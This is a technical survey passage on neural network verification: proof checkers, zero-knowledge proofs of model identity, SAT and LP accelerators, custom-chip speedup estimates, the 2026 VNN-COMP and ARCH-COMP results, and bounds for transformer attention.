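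A certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so rounding errors and bugs could affect it too. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The replacement calculates with unlimited precision, and the team was working on a formal proof that it is correct. These safeguards slow down checking, so it offers several modes that trade reliability against speed.

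George and colleagues introduced TorchLean in 2026. It formalises neural networks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Kushner and colleagues cite it among the methods that mostly verify models on development machines, which may calculate differently from the device where the network is deployed.

### From the proof to the model in use

A proof covers one set of weights under one kind of arithmetic. It may no longer apply if a company retrains the network, quantises it or moves it to a chip that rounds differently. Hardware faults, such as bits flipped by radiation or a deliberate attack, can also invalidate the proof. Kushner and colleagues are designing a systolic array that protects the most significant digits.

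People who use a model over the internet also cannot see which model produced an answer, so the provider could have substituted a cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out by showing cryptographically that a computation took place as stated, without revealing secret data such as the model's weights.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) applies the idea to language models one layer at a time. The provider first publishes a short code computed from the weights, which in practice no other weights would match. For each answer, it then proves that every layer used those weights and took the previous layer's output as its input. The user or an auditor checks these proofs and the links between them.

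The proofs are small, about 83 KB in total for a model with 12 layers, but they take a long time to produce. The table shows times for one layer. Wang measured the times in the first three rows on a CPU and projected the last one for a GPU.

| Width of the model | Proving attention | Proving the whole layer | Checking attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 22 s | 40 s | 0.4 s |
| 128 | 93 s | 94 s | 1.7 s |
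| 256 | 184 s | out of memory | 3.4 s |
| 768 (GPT-2), projected | 25 s | 68 s | |

The projected time for all 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 model is about 14 minutes per answer, or about two minutes with 12 GPUs working in parallel. Wang therefore recommends the method for audits and high-stakes decisions, not for live conversation.

Such a proof shows only which model ran, so a safety claim also needs a verifier's result, and both must apply to the same arithmetic. NanoZK uses fixed-point numbers and replaces functions such as the exponential with tables of 65,536 entries. Wang found almost no effect on how well the models predicted text, but a tiny average difference can still matter for an input whose margin is close to zero. The verifier would therefore have to prove the property for the fixed-point version, including its tables.

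## Dedicated chips: what has been built and what one could gain

Nobody appears to have published a chip designed for neural network verification. Verifiers that use accelerators run on ordinary ones. α,β-CROWN, for example, runs on GPUs through PyTorch, a general machine learning library, and CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, as Ladner and colleagues describe. Engineers have designed hardware for related tasks, such as interval arithmetic and solving logical formulas, and others have moved linear programming and general optimisation onto GPUs. Their results give some idea of what a verification chip could gain.

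### Interval arithmetic

An interval unit computes both ends of an interval in one operation and rounds each end outwards. Van Emden's *New Developments in Interval Arithmetic and Their Implications for Floating-Point Standardization* considers the prospect of a processor that does this as fast as ordinary arithmetic, so that guaranteed bounds would take no extra time.

Multiplication makes such a unit complicated. *Interval Semantics for Standard Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2008) explains that the signs of the numbers determine which ends to multiply. For [2, 3] × [4, 5], the lower ends give 8 and the upper ends give 15. For [−1, 2] × [−3, 4], the four possible products are 3, −4, −6 and 8, so the answer is [−6, 8], and both ends come from multiplying by 2. *Recycled Error Bits* (2013) reports that researchers have developed hardware support for this, but calls interval computation far more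 complicated and energy-intensive than its own method of extending precision.

A verifier can use a simpler circuit with two multipliers and a switch, because one of the two factors is a fixed weight, and its sign alone determines whether the interval's ends swap places.

Dedicated hardware would also make directed rounding more dependable. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) warns that a compiler may rearrange a program without respecting the rounding direction, and that a matrix library may ignore the direction the program has set. Changing direction is also slow on many processors, as *On the robustness of double-word addition algorithms* (2024) notes. A program can avoid the changes by storing each lower bound l as −l and rounding everything up, but it still depends on the library to round up. A unit with the rounding directions wired in would solve both problems.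 None of these proposals comes with a measured gain on neural networks.

### Solving logical formulas

Exact verifiers for quantised networks translate the network into a logical formula and run a SAT solver on it. The solver picks a variable, gives it a value and works out what follows. For example, if a is false and c is true in the clause "a or b or not c", b has to be true. Working out these consequences is called Boolean constraint propagation, and it takes up 80% to 90% of a solver's time, according to *HiM* (Han, Jeong and Lee, 2026).

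On an ordinary processor, propagation consists mostly of fetching clauses from memory, so accelerators keep the clauses next to the logic that checks them. *A Practical Reconfigurable Hardware Accelerator for Boolean Satisfiability Solvers* (2007) describes an early design that uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire, and leaves everything except propagation to software. The design in *FPGAs (Can Get Some) SATisfaction* (Govindasamy, Esfandiari and Garcia, 2023) swaps clauses in and out of the FPGA during the search, so a formula can be as large as the external memory allows. *SatIn* (Zhu, Rucker and colleagues, 2023) describes a custom chip in which every clause has its own small circuit and a network sends each new value to all of these circuits.

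Other chips compute inside the memory. *Snap-SAT* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes one that checks all clauses in a single clock cycle, and HiM also chooses the next variable inside the memory. *TurboSAT* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between Nvidia's GPUs and CPUs, without a new chip.

| Design | Hardware | Reported speedup | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
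| *A Practical Reconfigurable Hardware Accelerator for Boolean Satisfiability Solvers* | FPGA | 3.7 to 38.6 times, propagation only | software solvers | simulation |
| Govindasamy and colleagues | FPGA | up to 6 times | software alone | working system |
| Zhu and colleagues | custom chip | 72 times on average | Glucose, a 2016 competition winner | simulation |
| Xie and colleagues | in-memory chip | 7.5 to 151 times | software on a Xeon processor | manufactured chip |
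| Han and colleagues | in-memory chip | 26.7 times on average | MiniSAT | simulation of the finished layout |
| Dai and colleagues | GPU and CPU | up to 200 times or more | a leading CPU solver | working system |

The two largest figures don't apply to proofs. To verify a property, a solver has to show that the formula for a counterexample has no solution. Snap-SAT uses local search, which flips variables in unsatisfied clauses until every clause holds, so it can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists. The TurboSAT results are also for formulas that have a solution.

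HiM can prove that no solution exists, but its speed advantage over MiniSAT shrinks as problems grow. On formulas without a solution, it was 29 times faster than MiniSAT with 50 variables, 16 times with 75, 11 times with 100 and 8.7 times with 125. This is probably because MiniSAT learns new clauses from failed combinations, while HiM uses an older search method that does not. If the trend continued, MiniSAT would catch up at between 250 and 350 variables. *Accelerating Hybrid XOR-CNF Boolean Satisfiability Problems Natively with In-Memory Computing* (2025) reports projected results for another in-memory design on random problems with 20 and 50 variables.

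Formulas for neural networks are far larger. Even with ten Boolean variables per weight, an ACAS Xu network would need 130,000 variables, about a thousand times as many as the largest problem in the HiM tests. The reported results for all these accelerators are for random formulas or general SAT benchmarks, not neural networks.

The SAT designs show that speeding up only part of a program limits the overall gain. Zhu and colleagues point out that earlier accelerators left about 10% of the running time untouched, so the whole program could run at most ten times faster. SatIn therefore moves more than 99% of the work onto the chip. Han and colleagues found that once propagation is fast, choosing the next variable becomes the bottleneck. They estimate that HiM is 306 times faster than the same accelerator with a CPU making that choice.

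### Linear programming on GPUs

Complete verifiers relied on linear programming before bound propagation replaced it. The classic algorithms factorise large matrices, which is difficult to do in parallel on a GPU. PDLP, a family of solvers that began in 2021, needs only matrix-vector products. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes how it works. For the problem

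minimise c·x, subject to K·x ≥ q and l ≤ x ≤ u

the solver keeps a trial solution x and a list of multipliers y, one for each row of K. It repeats two updates:

x_new = clip(x − η(c − Kᵀy))

y_new = clip(y + σ(q − K(2·x_new − x)))

The first update lowers the objective and moves x towards satisfying the constraints, then "clip" returns each entry to its range. The second raises the multipliers of violated constraints and resets any negative multiplier to zero. The step sizes are η and σ.

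A version on an Nvidia H100 GPU solved the largest problems in a set of 383 22 times as fast as an earlier CPU version. How it compares with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver that ran on 16 processor threads, depends on the accuracy required. After Gurobi had simplified the problems, its best method averaged 4.7 seconds at a tolerance of 10^−4, and the GPU solver averaged 5.0. At 10^−8, the averages were 5.0 seconds for Gurobi and 18.1 for the GPU solver. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025), in *cuPDLPx*, report that newer software achieves speedups of 7 to 11.5 times over an earlier GPU version, partly by combining many small GPU operations into fewer large ones.

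Low accuracy need not make a verifier unsound. For any y without negative entries, the minimum over the box of

c·x + y·(q − K·x)

is a true lower limit, because the second term is never positive for an x that satisfies the constraints. The β multipliers in β-CROWN work in the same way, and an inaccurate y only loosens the limit. Lu and Tang (2026), in *H-PDLP*, designed their solver to return the multipliers that a verifier needs to discard an impossible subproblem as well.

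PDLP also suits branch and bound, since subproblems share a constraint matrix and differ only in their limits. *PaNGEA* (2026) presents a solver that stores the trial solutions for B subproblems as the columns of one matrix and updates them together. *B³-PWL* (2026) also solves linear programs in batches, for problems with piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU.

The published applications of PDLP include data centre traffic, electricity planning and marketing, but not neural network verification. Verification researchers had already built a similar solver, described in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), for a tighter relaxation that also tracks products of pairs of values. It gives a valid bound after every step and avoids storing the large matrices. A linear programming solver is less useful for the usual linear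 relaxation of a ReLU network, because α-CROWN and β-CROWN can already reach the same bounds.

### GEAR: from verification to general optimisation

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, applied bound propagation outside verification. Their GPU solver, released in November 2026, looks for the best solution to problems with nonlinear constraints and proves that no better one exists.

A bound on the objective alone is not enough for such problems. Suppose the task is to minimise x between 0 and 1, subject to x ≥ ½. The answer is ½, but in any box that contains 0, the lower limit on x stays at 0 however often the solver splits. Much as β-CROWN does with split conditions, GEAR adds the constraint with a multiplier λ and bounds

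x + λ(½ − x)

With λ = 1 the expression equals ½ everywhere, which is the exact answer. GEAR first uses bound propagation to replace each nonlinear constraint with a linear bound. It processes thousands of boxes in one batch and uses the same linear bounds to discard boxes, look for good solutions and decide where to split.

The team tested GEAR on 505 problems, with a limit of 180 seconds each, on a workstation with one Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. GEAR solved 421, compared with 401 for Gurobi and 364 for the open-source solver SCIP. GEAR also solved 16 problems that none of the six global solvers in the comparison could solve. All 16 contain exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms.

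The GPU let GEAR solve more problems, but GEAR was still slow. On problems that both GEAR and another global solver could solve, the fastest other solver typically took 0.03 to 0.06 seconds, while GEAR took 4 to 29 seconds. GEAR solved none of the 26 problems with more than 1,000 variables. On large models such as water networks, Gurobi processed at least 2,900 subproblems per second. GEAR's search on the CPU processed at most 207, and its GPU bounds were too loose to close most of the remaining gap.

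The team also built up the solver in stages. Bound propagation with an ordinary attack, the usual combination in verifiers, solved none of the problems. Simplifying the problems first and adding solving methods that run on the CPU raised the total to 219, and the remaining GPU methods added 202. The CPU therefore remained essential. These were general optimisation problems, and the tests included no neural networks.

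### Computing the most significant digits first

In July 2026, Kushner and colleagues addressed a different problem by proposing a chip that would run a verified network in a way that prevents rounding from invalidating the proof. Its systolic array would compute the leading digits of each result first and stop once it had enough digits.

Ordinary addition starts with the last digit because carries move to the left. The proposed design avoids this by allowing the digits −1, 0 and 1 in base 2, so that a later digit can correct an earlier one. Its addition rule comes from earlier work by Ciaffaglione and Di Gianantonio. The adder reads the first digit of each number and stores their sum as i. It then repeats these steps:

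1. Read the next digits, a and b, and compute j = 2i + a + b.
2. If j is above 2, output 1 and set i to j − 4. If j is below −2, output −1 and set i to j + 4. Otherwise, output 0 and set i to j.

The output is half the sum, which keeps it between −1 and 1. For example, 0.75 has the digits 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5 has the digits 1, 0, 0, 0. The adder starts with i = 2. The next digits give j = 5, so it outputs 1 and sets i to 1. The next two values of j are 2 and 4, for which it outputs 0 and 1. The output digits are therefore 1, 0, 1, which represent ½ + ⅛ = 0.625, half the sum of 1.25.

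A ReLU often needs only the first of these digits. If it is 1, the number cannot be negative, because all the later digits together can subtract at most ½. If it is −1, the number cannot be positive, so the ReLU returns 0 and the chip can skip the rest of that calculation.

Kushner and colleagues used a software version to measure how far a network has to compute. It uses blocks of 8-bit floating-point numbers instead of single digits. The table shows how many blocks each comparison needed in one example network.

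| Layer type | Comparisons | Average blocks | Maximum blocks | Needed more than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 5.29 million | 1.004 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Max-pooling | 3.63 million | 1.229 | 1,151 | 18.3% |
| Whole network | 8.92 million | 1.095 | 1,151 | 7.7% |

Max-pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. When two values are exactly equal but come from different calculations, no leading block can separate them, so the program has to continue to the end. The longest comparisons were ties of this kind. A chip would have to handle these delays without holding up the rest of the array.

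The software is complete but has a large overhead. The hardware is still in progress, so no speed measurements for the chip exist yet. If the chip works as planned, it will only make the answers of a verified network more trustworthy, not speed up the search for a proof.

### What a verification chip could add

A chip for verification could have four features that today's accelerators lack or provide only in part:

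- **Paired bounds.** Each cell would hold one weight and update a lower and an upper limit together.
- **Directed rounding in the matrix units.** The cell would round one limit down and the other up.
- **On-chip handling of subproblems.** The chip would choose splits, discard proved cases and apply the ReLU slopes without sending data back to main memory or to a CPU.
- **More memory.** Vorobyov and Ilyushin name memory as the bottleneck of bound propagation.

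A chip with hardware support for paired bounds and directed rounding could run a single pass with directed rounding about six times faster than a Rubin GPU, which has to use its slower ordinary units and do twice the multiplications. α-CROWN would gain much less, because only its final pass needs directed rounding. With 20 optimisation steps before that pass, the total time would fall from the equivalent of 26 steps to 21, a speedup of only 1.24 times.

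Keeping data on the chip helps more when layers are narrow. To go back through a ReLU layer, a GPU reads each coefficient and its slope and writes the result, which moves 12 bytes per coefficient at 32 bits per number. At Rubin's peak rates, this takes 11% as long as the matrix product for layers of 1,024 neurons and 43% as long for layers of 256. Avoiding it would make these steps 1.1 and 1.4 times as fast, respectively. But a programmer can already get much of this gain on a GPU by combining the two operations, as Lu and colleagues did for linear programming.

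On-chip memory is also too small for the largest batches. The network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons has 25 KB of slopes per subproblem, so 100 MB would be enough for only 4,000 subproblems. A custom chip would probably use the same kind of main memory as GPUs, so it would have no clear advantage in capacity.

A custom chip could leave out the 4-bit arithmetic that verifiers cannot use, but this would free less space than one would expect from the advertised speeds. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant binary digits it handles. A 32-bit number has 24 such digits and a 4-bit number has two, so one 32-bit multiplier takes up about as much space as 144 4-bit multipliers. By this estimate, the space Rubin uses for its 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second would provide about 350 trillion at 32 bits, compared with the 400 trillion it already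 offers for matrix products.

All these gains apply to only part of a verifier's work. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when a chip makes a share p of the running time s times faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If matrix products take 80% of a verifier's running time, even an infinitely fast matrix unit would make the verifier at most five times faster, because the other 20% remains.

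Published profiles of verifiers are scarce. *Veriphi* (2026) gives one for a program built on auto_LiRPA. GPU computations took 25.75% of the time, PyTorch operations 18.78%, the auto_LiRPA library 12.32%, and synchronisation between CPU and GPU 6.23%. GPU computations are the largest listed item, but more than a third of the time is not itemised, so these figures do not establish the paper's conclusion that GPU computations dominate. The profiled session lasted almost seven hours and included training, so the shares for verification alone may be quite different.

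The table applies Amdahl's law to these figures and to two more favourable cases. The second row assumes that the chip speeds up the PyTorch and auto_LiRPA work as well as the GPU computations. The estimates above give a speedup of roughly twofold for α-CROWN on narrow layers and sixfold for passes that all need directed rounding.

| Share of time the chip speeds up | That part 2 times faster | That part 6 times faster | That part takes no time |
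|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 57% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 100 |

A realistic speedup over a GPU is therefore about 1.4 to 3 times. A larger speedup would require moving nearly the whole verifier onto the chip, as SatIn and HiM do for SAT. That would be difficult for the newest methods. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a CPU solver looks for cuts while the GPU computes bounds, so a faster matrix unit would not speed up the CPU's part. When every split doubles the number of open cases, a threefold speedup lets the search go fewer than two levels deeper in the same time.

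### A custom chip or a better GPU

Better software can bring gains of the same size without a new chip, as Luna did over auto_LiRPA on the same GPU. Better algorithms can bring larger gains, but a chip designed around β-CROWN in 2021 might not have supported the sorting that complete clipping needs. Comparisons with software can also age quickly. When the SatIn paper appeared in 2023, the solver it used as a baseline was already seven years old.

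General accelerators also keep improving in ways that help verifiers. The H100 used in the linear programming tests, a 2022 design, has 80 GB of memory and 2 TB per second of bandwidth. Rubin, four years later, has 3.6 times the memory and 11 times the bandwidth. At that pace, bandwidth more than triples in two years, so a custom chip's threefold lead could disappear soon after launch wherever memory bandwidth is the limit. Companies that buy GPUs for AI pay for this progress, while the maker of a verification chip would have to recover its design costs from a small market.

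The case for a custom chip is stronger where precision or energy matters most. Between the H100 and Rubin, the peak rate of the ordinary 64-bit units rose only from 26 to 33 trillion operations per second, so a lead in precise arithmetic could last longer than one in bandwidth. In every test, HiM used at least 45,000 times less energy than MiniSAT on a server processor. Even a much smaller saving could matter for a drone that had to verify an updated controller in flight. But most verification happens before deployment, on machines with ample power.

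A cheaper option would be for GPU makers to let programs choose the rounding direction in the matrix units, as programs already can in the ordinary arithmetic units. By the estimates above, this change alone would make a careful pass about three times faster, and verifiers would keep the memory, software and yearly improvements of a general accelerator.

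## What verifiers can prove today

The field's annual competition is the best public measure of what verifiers can do on existing chips. In 2026, 13 tools competed, and the main part of the competition covered 3,373 properties of 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved or found a counterexample to 3,164 of the properties (94%). The significance of this figure depends on which networks and properties the competition includes.

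### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues group the properties into 24 benchmarks. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each property, and in most benchmarks the limits add up to no more than six hours. Teams could choose from three equally priced cloud machines. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, one has 32 cores and an Nvidia A10G GPU, and one has 8 cores and an older V100 GPU. Ten tools, including NNV, ran on the A10G machine, but NNV uses the GPU only for a method that gives probabilistic guarantees and runs everything else on the processor.

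For each benchmark, the organisers add up each tool's points and rescale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. The highest possible overall score is therefore 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and two that ran without a GPU. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that one of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, entered as a baseline. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases.

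| Place | Tool | GPU | Score | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | yes | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | yes | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | yes | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | yes | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | no | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 11 | nnenum | no | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |

A score of 100 on a benchmark means only that no other tool did better. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on a set of traffic sign classifiers by finding counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

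Easy problems also raise the 94%. Almost a third of the properties come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN decided all of them. Without that benchmark, it decided 91% of the properties. More than a third of its answers were counterexamples, so many of the networks it analysed did not have the property being checked.

The entrants also influence what the competition measures. They vote on which benchmarks belong in the main part and can adjust their tools' settings for each one. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and teams behind other tools proposed several more.

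α,β-CROWN left 208 properties undecided and got one wrong. Of the undecided ones, 200 concern image classifiers.

### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck, which came second in its first year, was largely written by an AI coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it this way in two months. It combines known methods, such as zonotopes and α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound search on the GPU that its developers call "maybe new".

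Vibecheck decided only 56 fewer properties than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research by several groups. It fell furthest behind on the traffic sign classifiers, small vision transformers and networks for computer systems. The organisers found no wrong answers from Vibecheck in the main part of the competition, and it scored highest on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. Its code could still be unsound, because the competition catches only some false proofs.

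The result suggests that writing fast verification software now takes much less work than it used to. If so, moving a verifier to a different kind of chip should also take less work, which would remove one of the reasons to stay with GPUs. But the result is not evidence that an AI agent can build a verifier without expert help, because Bak is one of the competition's organisers and the original author of nnenum, and most of the methods had already been published.

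### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The networks in the main part range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of benchmarks, ordered by the size of their largest network.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable controllers | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
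| CORA (images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Camera movement | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Computer systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
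| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest network in the table was among the hardest for most tools. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties of the stable controllers, and the other eleven tools proved none. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has half a million times as many parameters. SuperSimple decided 149 of the 150 malware properties but only 92 of the 186 for ACAS Xu, although even the smallest malware network has nearly eight times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network.

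How hard a property is to verify depends more on the size of the input set than on the size of the network. An ACAS Xu property can cover wide ranges of distances, angles and speeds, which leaves many neurons that could be either on or off. The camera movement benchmark has much larger networks, but its properties cover tiny movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. In the VGG-16 benchmark, some properties let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change.

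The number of inputs also matters, because a verifier can split the ranges of a few inputs but not of thousands. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. Five tools decided all 32 of their properties.

In the image generation benchmark, a generator turns only five numbers into a picture of a car at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A proof can therefore cover a range of realistic pictures instead of small changes to individual pixels, but it covers only pictures that the generator can produce.

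The ReluSplitter benchmark shows most directly that how hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen wrote a program that turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. This makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it is true. The benchmark has 120 properties, covering both original and rewritten networks. SuperSimple decided 52 of them, PyRAT decided 94, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 120.

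The choice of properties also affects the results. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks exclude images for which plain CROWN could already prove robustness. α,β-CROWN's 127 proofs on CIFAR-100 are therefore all for harder cases, and its success rate on randomly chosen images would be higher. The proposer of a benchmark on certified training deliberately included properties that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide in 1,000 seconds. The competition needs hard problems to distinguish between tools, but this means its percentages can't be used to estimate how many properties of an ordinary network a verifier could prove.

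### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

The ACAS Xu networks have been a standard test since 2017, so results on them show how much verifiers have improved. The original proofs took seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186 properties within the limit of 116 seconds per property.

The table compares the original results for three of the properties with results from 2026. The 2026 times exclude program startup, which took 0.9 seconds for nnenum, 5.6 for α,β-CROWN and 7.5 for PyRAT.

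| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder, 45 networks | 4 networks undecided | PyRAT proved all 45, each in under 3 seconds |
| Head-on intruder, 42 networks | proved in just under 8 hours in total | nnenum proved all 42 in about 17 seconds in total |
| Nearly the whole input range, one network | undecided | α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds |

The last property turned out to be false, so an attack could settle it without a proof. The hardest true properties still take noticeably longer to prove than the rest. One took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds and nnenum 67 seconds.

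### How much is due to hardware?

On ACAS Xu, most of the progress since 2017 came from better algorithms. nnenum proved all 139 true properties without a GPU, and on the head-on property it was about 1,600 times faster than Reluplex. Even if Reluplex used a single core and nnenum gained a 64-fold speedup from its 64 virtual cores, a factor of about 25 would remain, which is far more than individual processor cores have improved since 2017.

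More time or a faster chip would also have helped SuperSimple little, because it stops when its bounds are too loose. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, and each proof took less than ten of the 116 seconds allowed. The other 85 needed tighter bounds or a search through cases, and nnenum proved them on the same type of machine.

Across the main part, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A standard attack on an ordinary processor can therefore refute most of the false properties. More advanced methods and GPUs make a much larger difference for proofs.

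GPUs matter more for the large image classifiers. In the Luna comparison, auto_LiRPA ran out of time on half of the CIFAR-100 problems without a GPU and finished all of them with one. The competition can't measure this effect precisely, because no team ran the same tool on both kinds of machine. SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100, which may be due to its slower hardware, its lack of search or the removal of the easy cases.

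The previous year's rankings show that a GPU is not always decisive. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that PyRAT came third on the machine without a GPU, ahead of two tools that ran on a machine with one. PyRAT switched to a GPU in 2026 and came third again, but the field was larger and PyRAT itself had changed, so the two placings do not measure the effect of the switch.

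Both competitions offered the same three machines, so better hardware cannot explain any improvement by a tool that used the same machine in both years. The α,β-CROWN team reported in 2025 that clipping had cut the size of the search and the running time by more than half for stable controllers. A chip would have to be more than twice as fast to give the same reduction in time.

### Controllers that steer a physical system

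An ACAS Xu proof covers a single decision, but a controller makes many in a row, and each affects the situation it faces next. Proving that an aircraft or a car stays safe requires closed-loop verification, which covers the network and the physical system together. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate annual competition for this task. Four tools attempted some or all of its 12 benchmarks.

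The tools compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. They start with a set of possible initial states and repeat three steps:

1. Bound the network's outputs for all states in the current set.
2. Use the equations of motion to compute where the system could go under those outputs until the controller's next decision.
3. Check that the new set avoids unsafe states, then use it as the next starting point.

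Each set is slightly too large, and these small errors can build up. If the sets grew 10% too wide at every step and nothing counteracted this, they would be 117 times too wide after 50 steps. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces the error, but the tool must then repeat the whole calculation for each piece.

The table shows the times of three of the tools. "Unknown" means the tool could not prove the property for the full initial set.

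| Task | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Bring a drone to a set height | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle, ordinary training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | unknown |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Control a double pendulum | 20 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
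| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | unknown | unknown | not attempted |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | 40 | unknown | not attempted | unknown |

These controllers are tiny compared with the networks in the main competition, with at most about 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers each. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, had to split the drone's initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the drone property only for an initial set a hundredth as wide in each direction.

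The pole controller makes 50 decisions per second for ten seconds. CORA succeeded only when each of the four starting values was limited to 40% of its original range, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. The spacecraft's controller and equations of motion are simple, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of its distance from the target, and no tool has proved that the spacecraft stays within that limit.

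One benchmark is a vertical counterpart to ACAS Xu, in which nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. In the full problem, the pilot can respond to most advisories with any of several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach handled two simplified versions, in which the pilot always chooses either the middle acceleration or the worst one. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, they proved safety with the middle choice and found a violation with the worst, so the result depends on the pilot's assumed response as well as on the networks.

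A tool's assumptions about timing can also change its result. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the controller as if it acted continuously instead of at fixed intervals. On a single pendulum, this led it to find a violation where the other three tools had proved the property.

Faster matrix units would speed up only part of this work. CROWN-Reach can bound the network on a GPU, but it computes the physical motion on a CPU. The competition's server had a 64-core CPU and no listed GPU. Sasaki and colleagues reused the 2025 benchmarks and server, and the set of solved problems hardly changed, but better software cut JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

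Verifying the stable controllers in the main competition does not require following the long chain of steps. Their designers train a second network to compute a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should fall at every step. If a verifier proves that it falls from every state in a region the system cannot leave, the system must settle down, however many steps that takes. The verifier then has to check only one step, so it can use the same GPU methods as for any other network. To make this possible, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. The proof applies to that approximation, so engineers still have to show that the real drone behaves closely enough like it.

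## Transformers and language models

The drone benchmark contains only linear layers and ReLUs. Language models are transformers, and their attention layers multiply together numbers that all depend on the input. Verifiers bound such products much less tightly than they bound ReLUs, so a transformer with 70,000 parameters can be harder to verify than an image classifier with 138 million.

### What an attention layer computes

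For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. Each is the token's current numbers multiplied by a fixed weight matrix. To update token i, the layer compares its query with the key of every token j and gets a score

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

where d is the length of the lists. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + ⋯ + exp(s_in))

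The weights are positive and sum to one. The layer's output for token i is the weighted average of all the values, w_i1·v_1 + ⋯ + w_in·v_n. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute these averages in parallel, each with its own matrices.

Computing the queries, keys and values is linear, so bound propagation handles it without error. The difficulty begins with the scores.

### Products of two uncertain numbers

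In a linear layer, one factor in every product is a fixed weight. In a score, both factors can change with the input. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. The graph of q·k is a saddle, and CROWN has to enclose it between flat planes. Since (1 + q)(1 + k) and (1 − q)(1 − k) are never negative, multiplying them out gives two valid lower planes:

q·k ≥ −q − k − 1

q·k ≥ q + k − 1

Each plane touches the saddle along two edges of the square and lies far below it at the opposite corner. For example, at q = k = 1 the product is 1, but the first plane gives −3.

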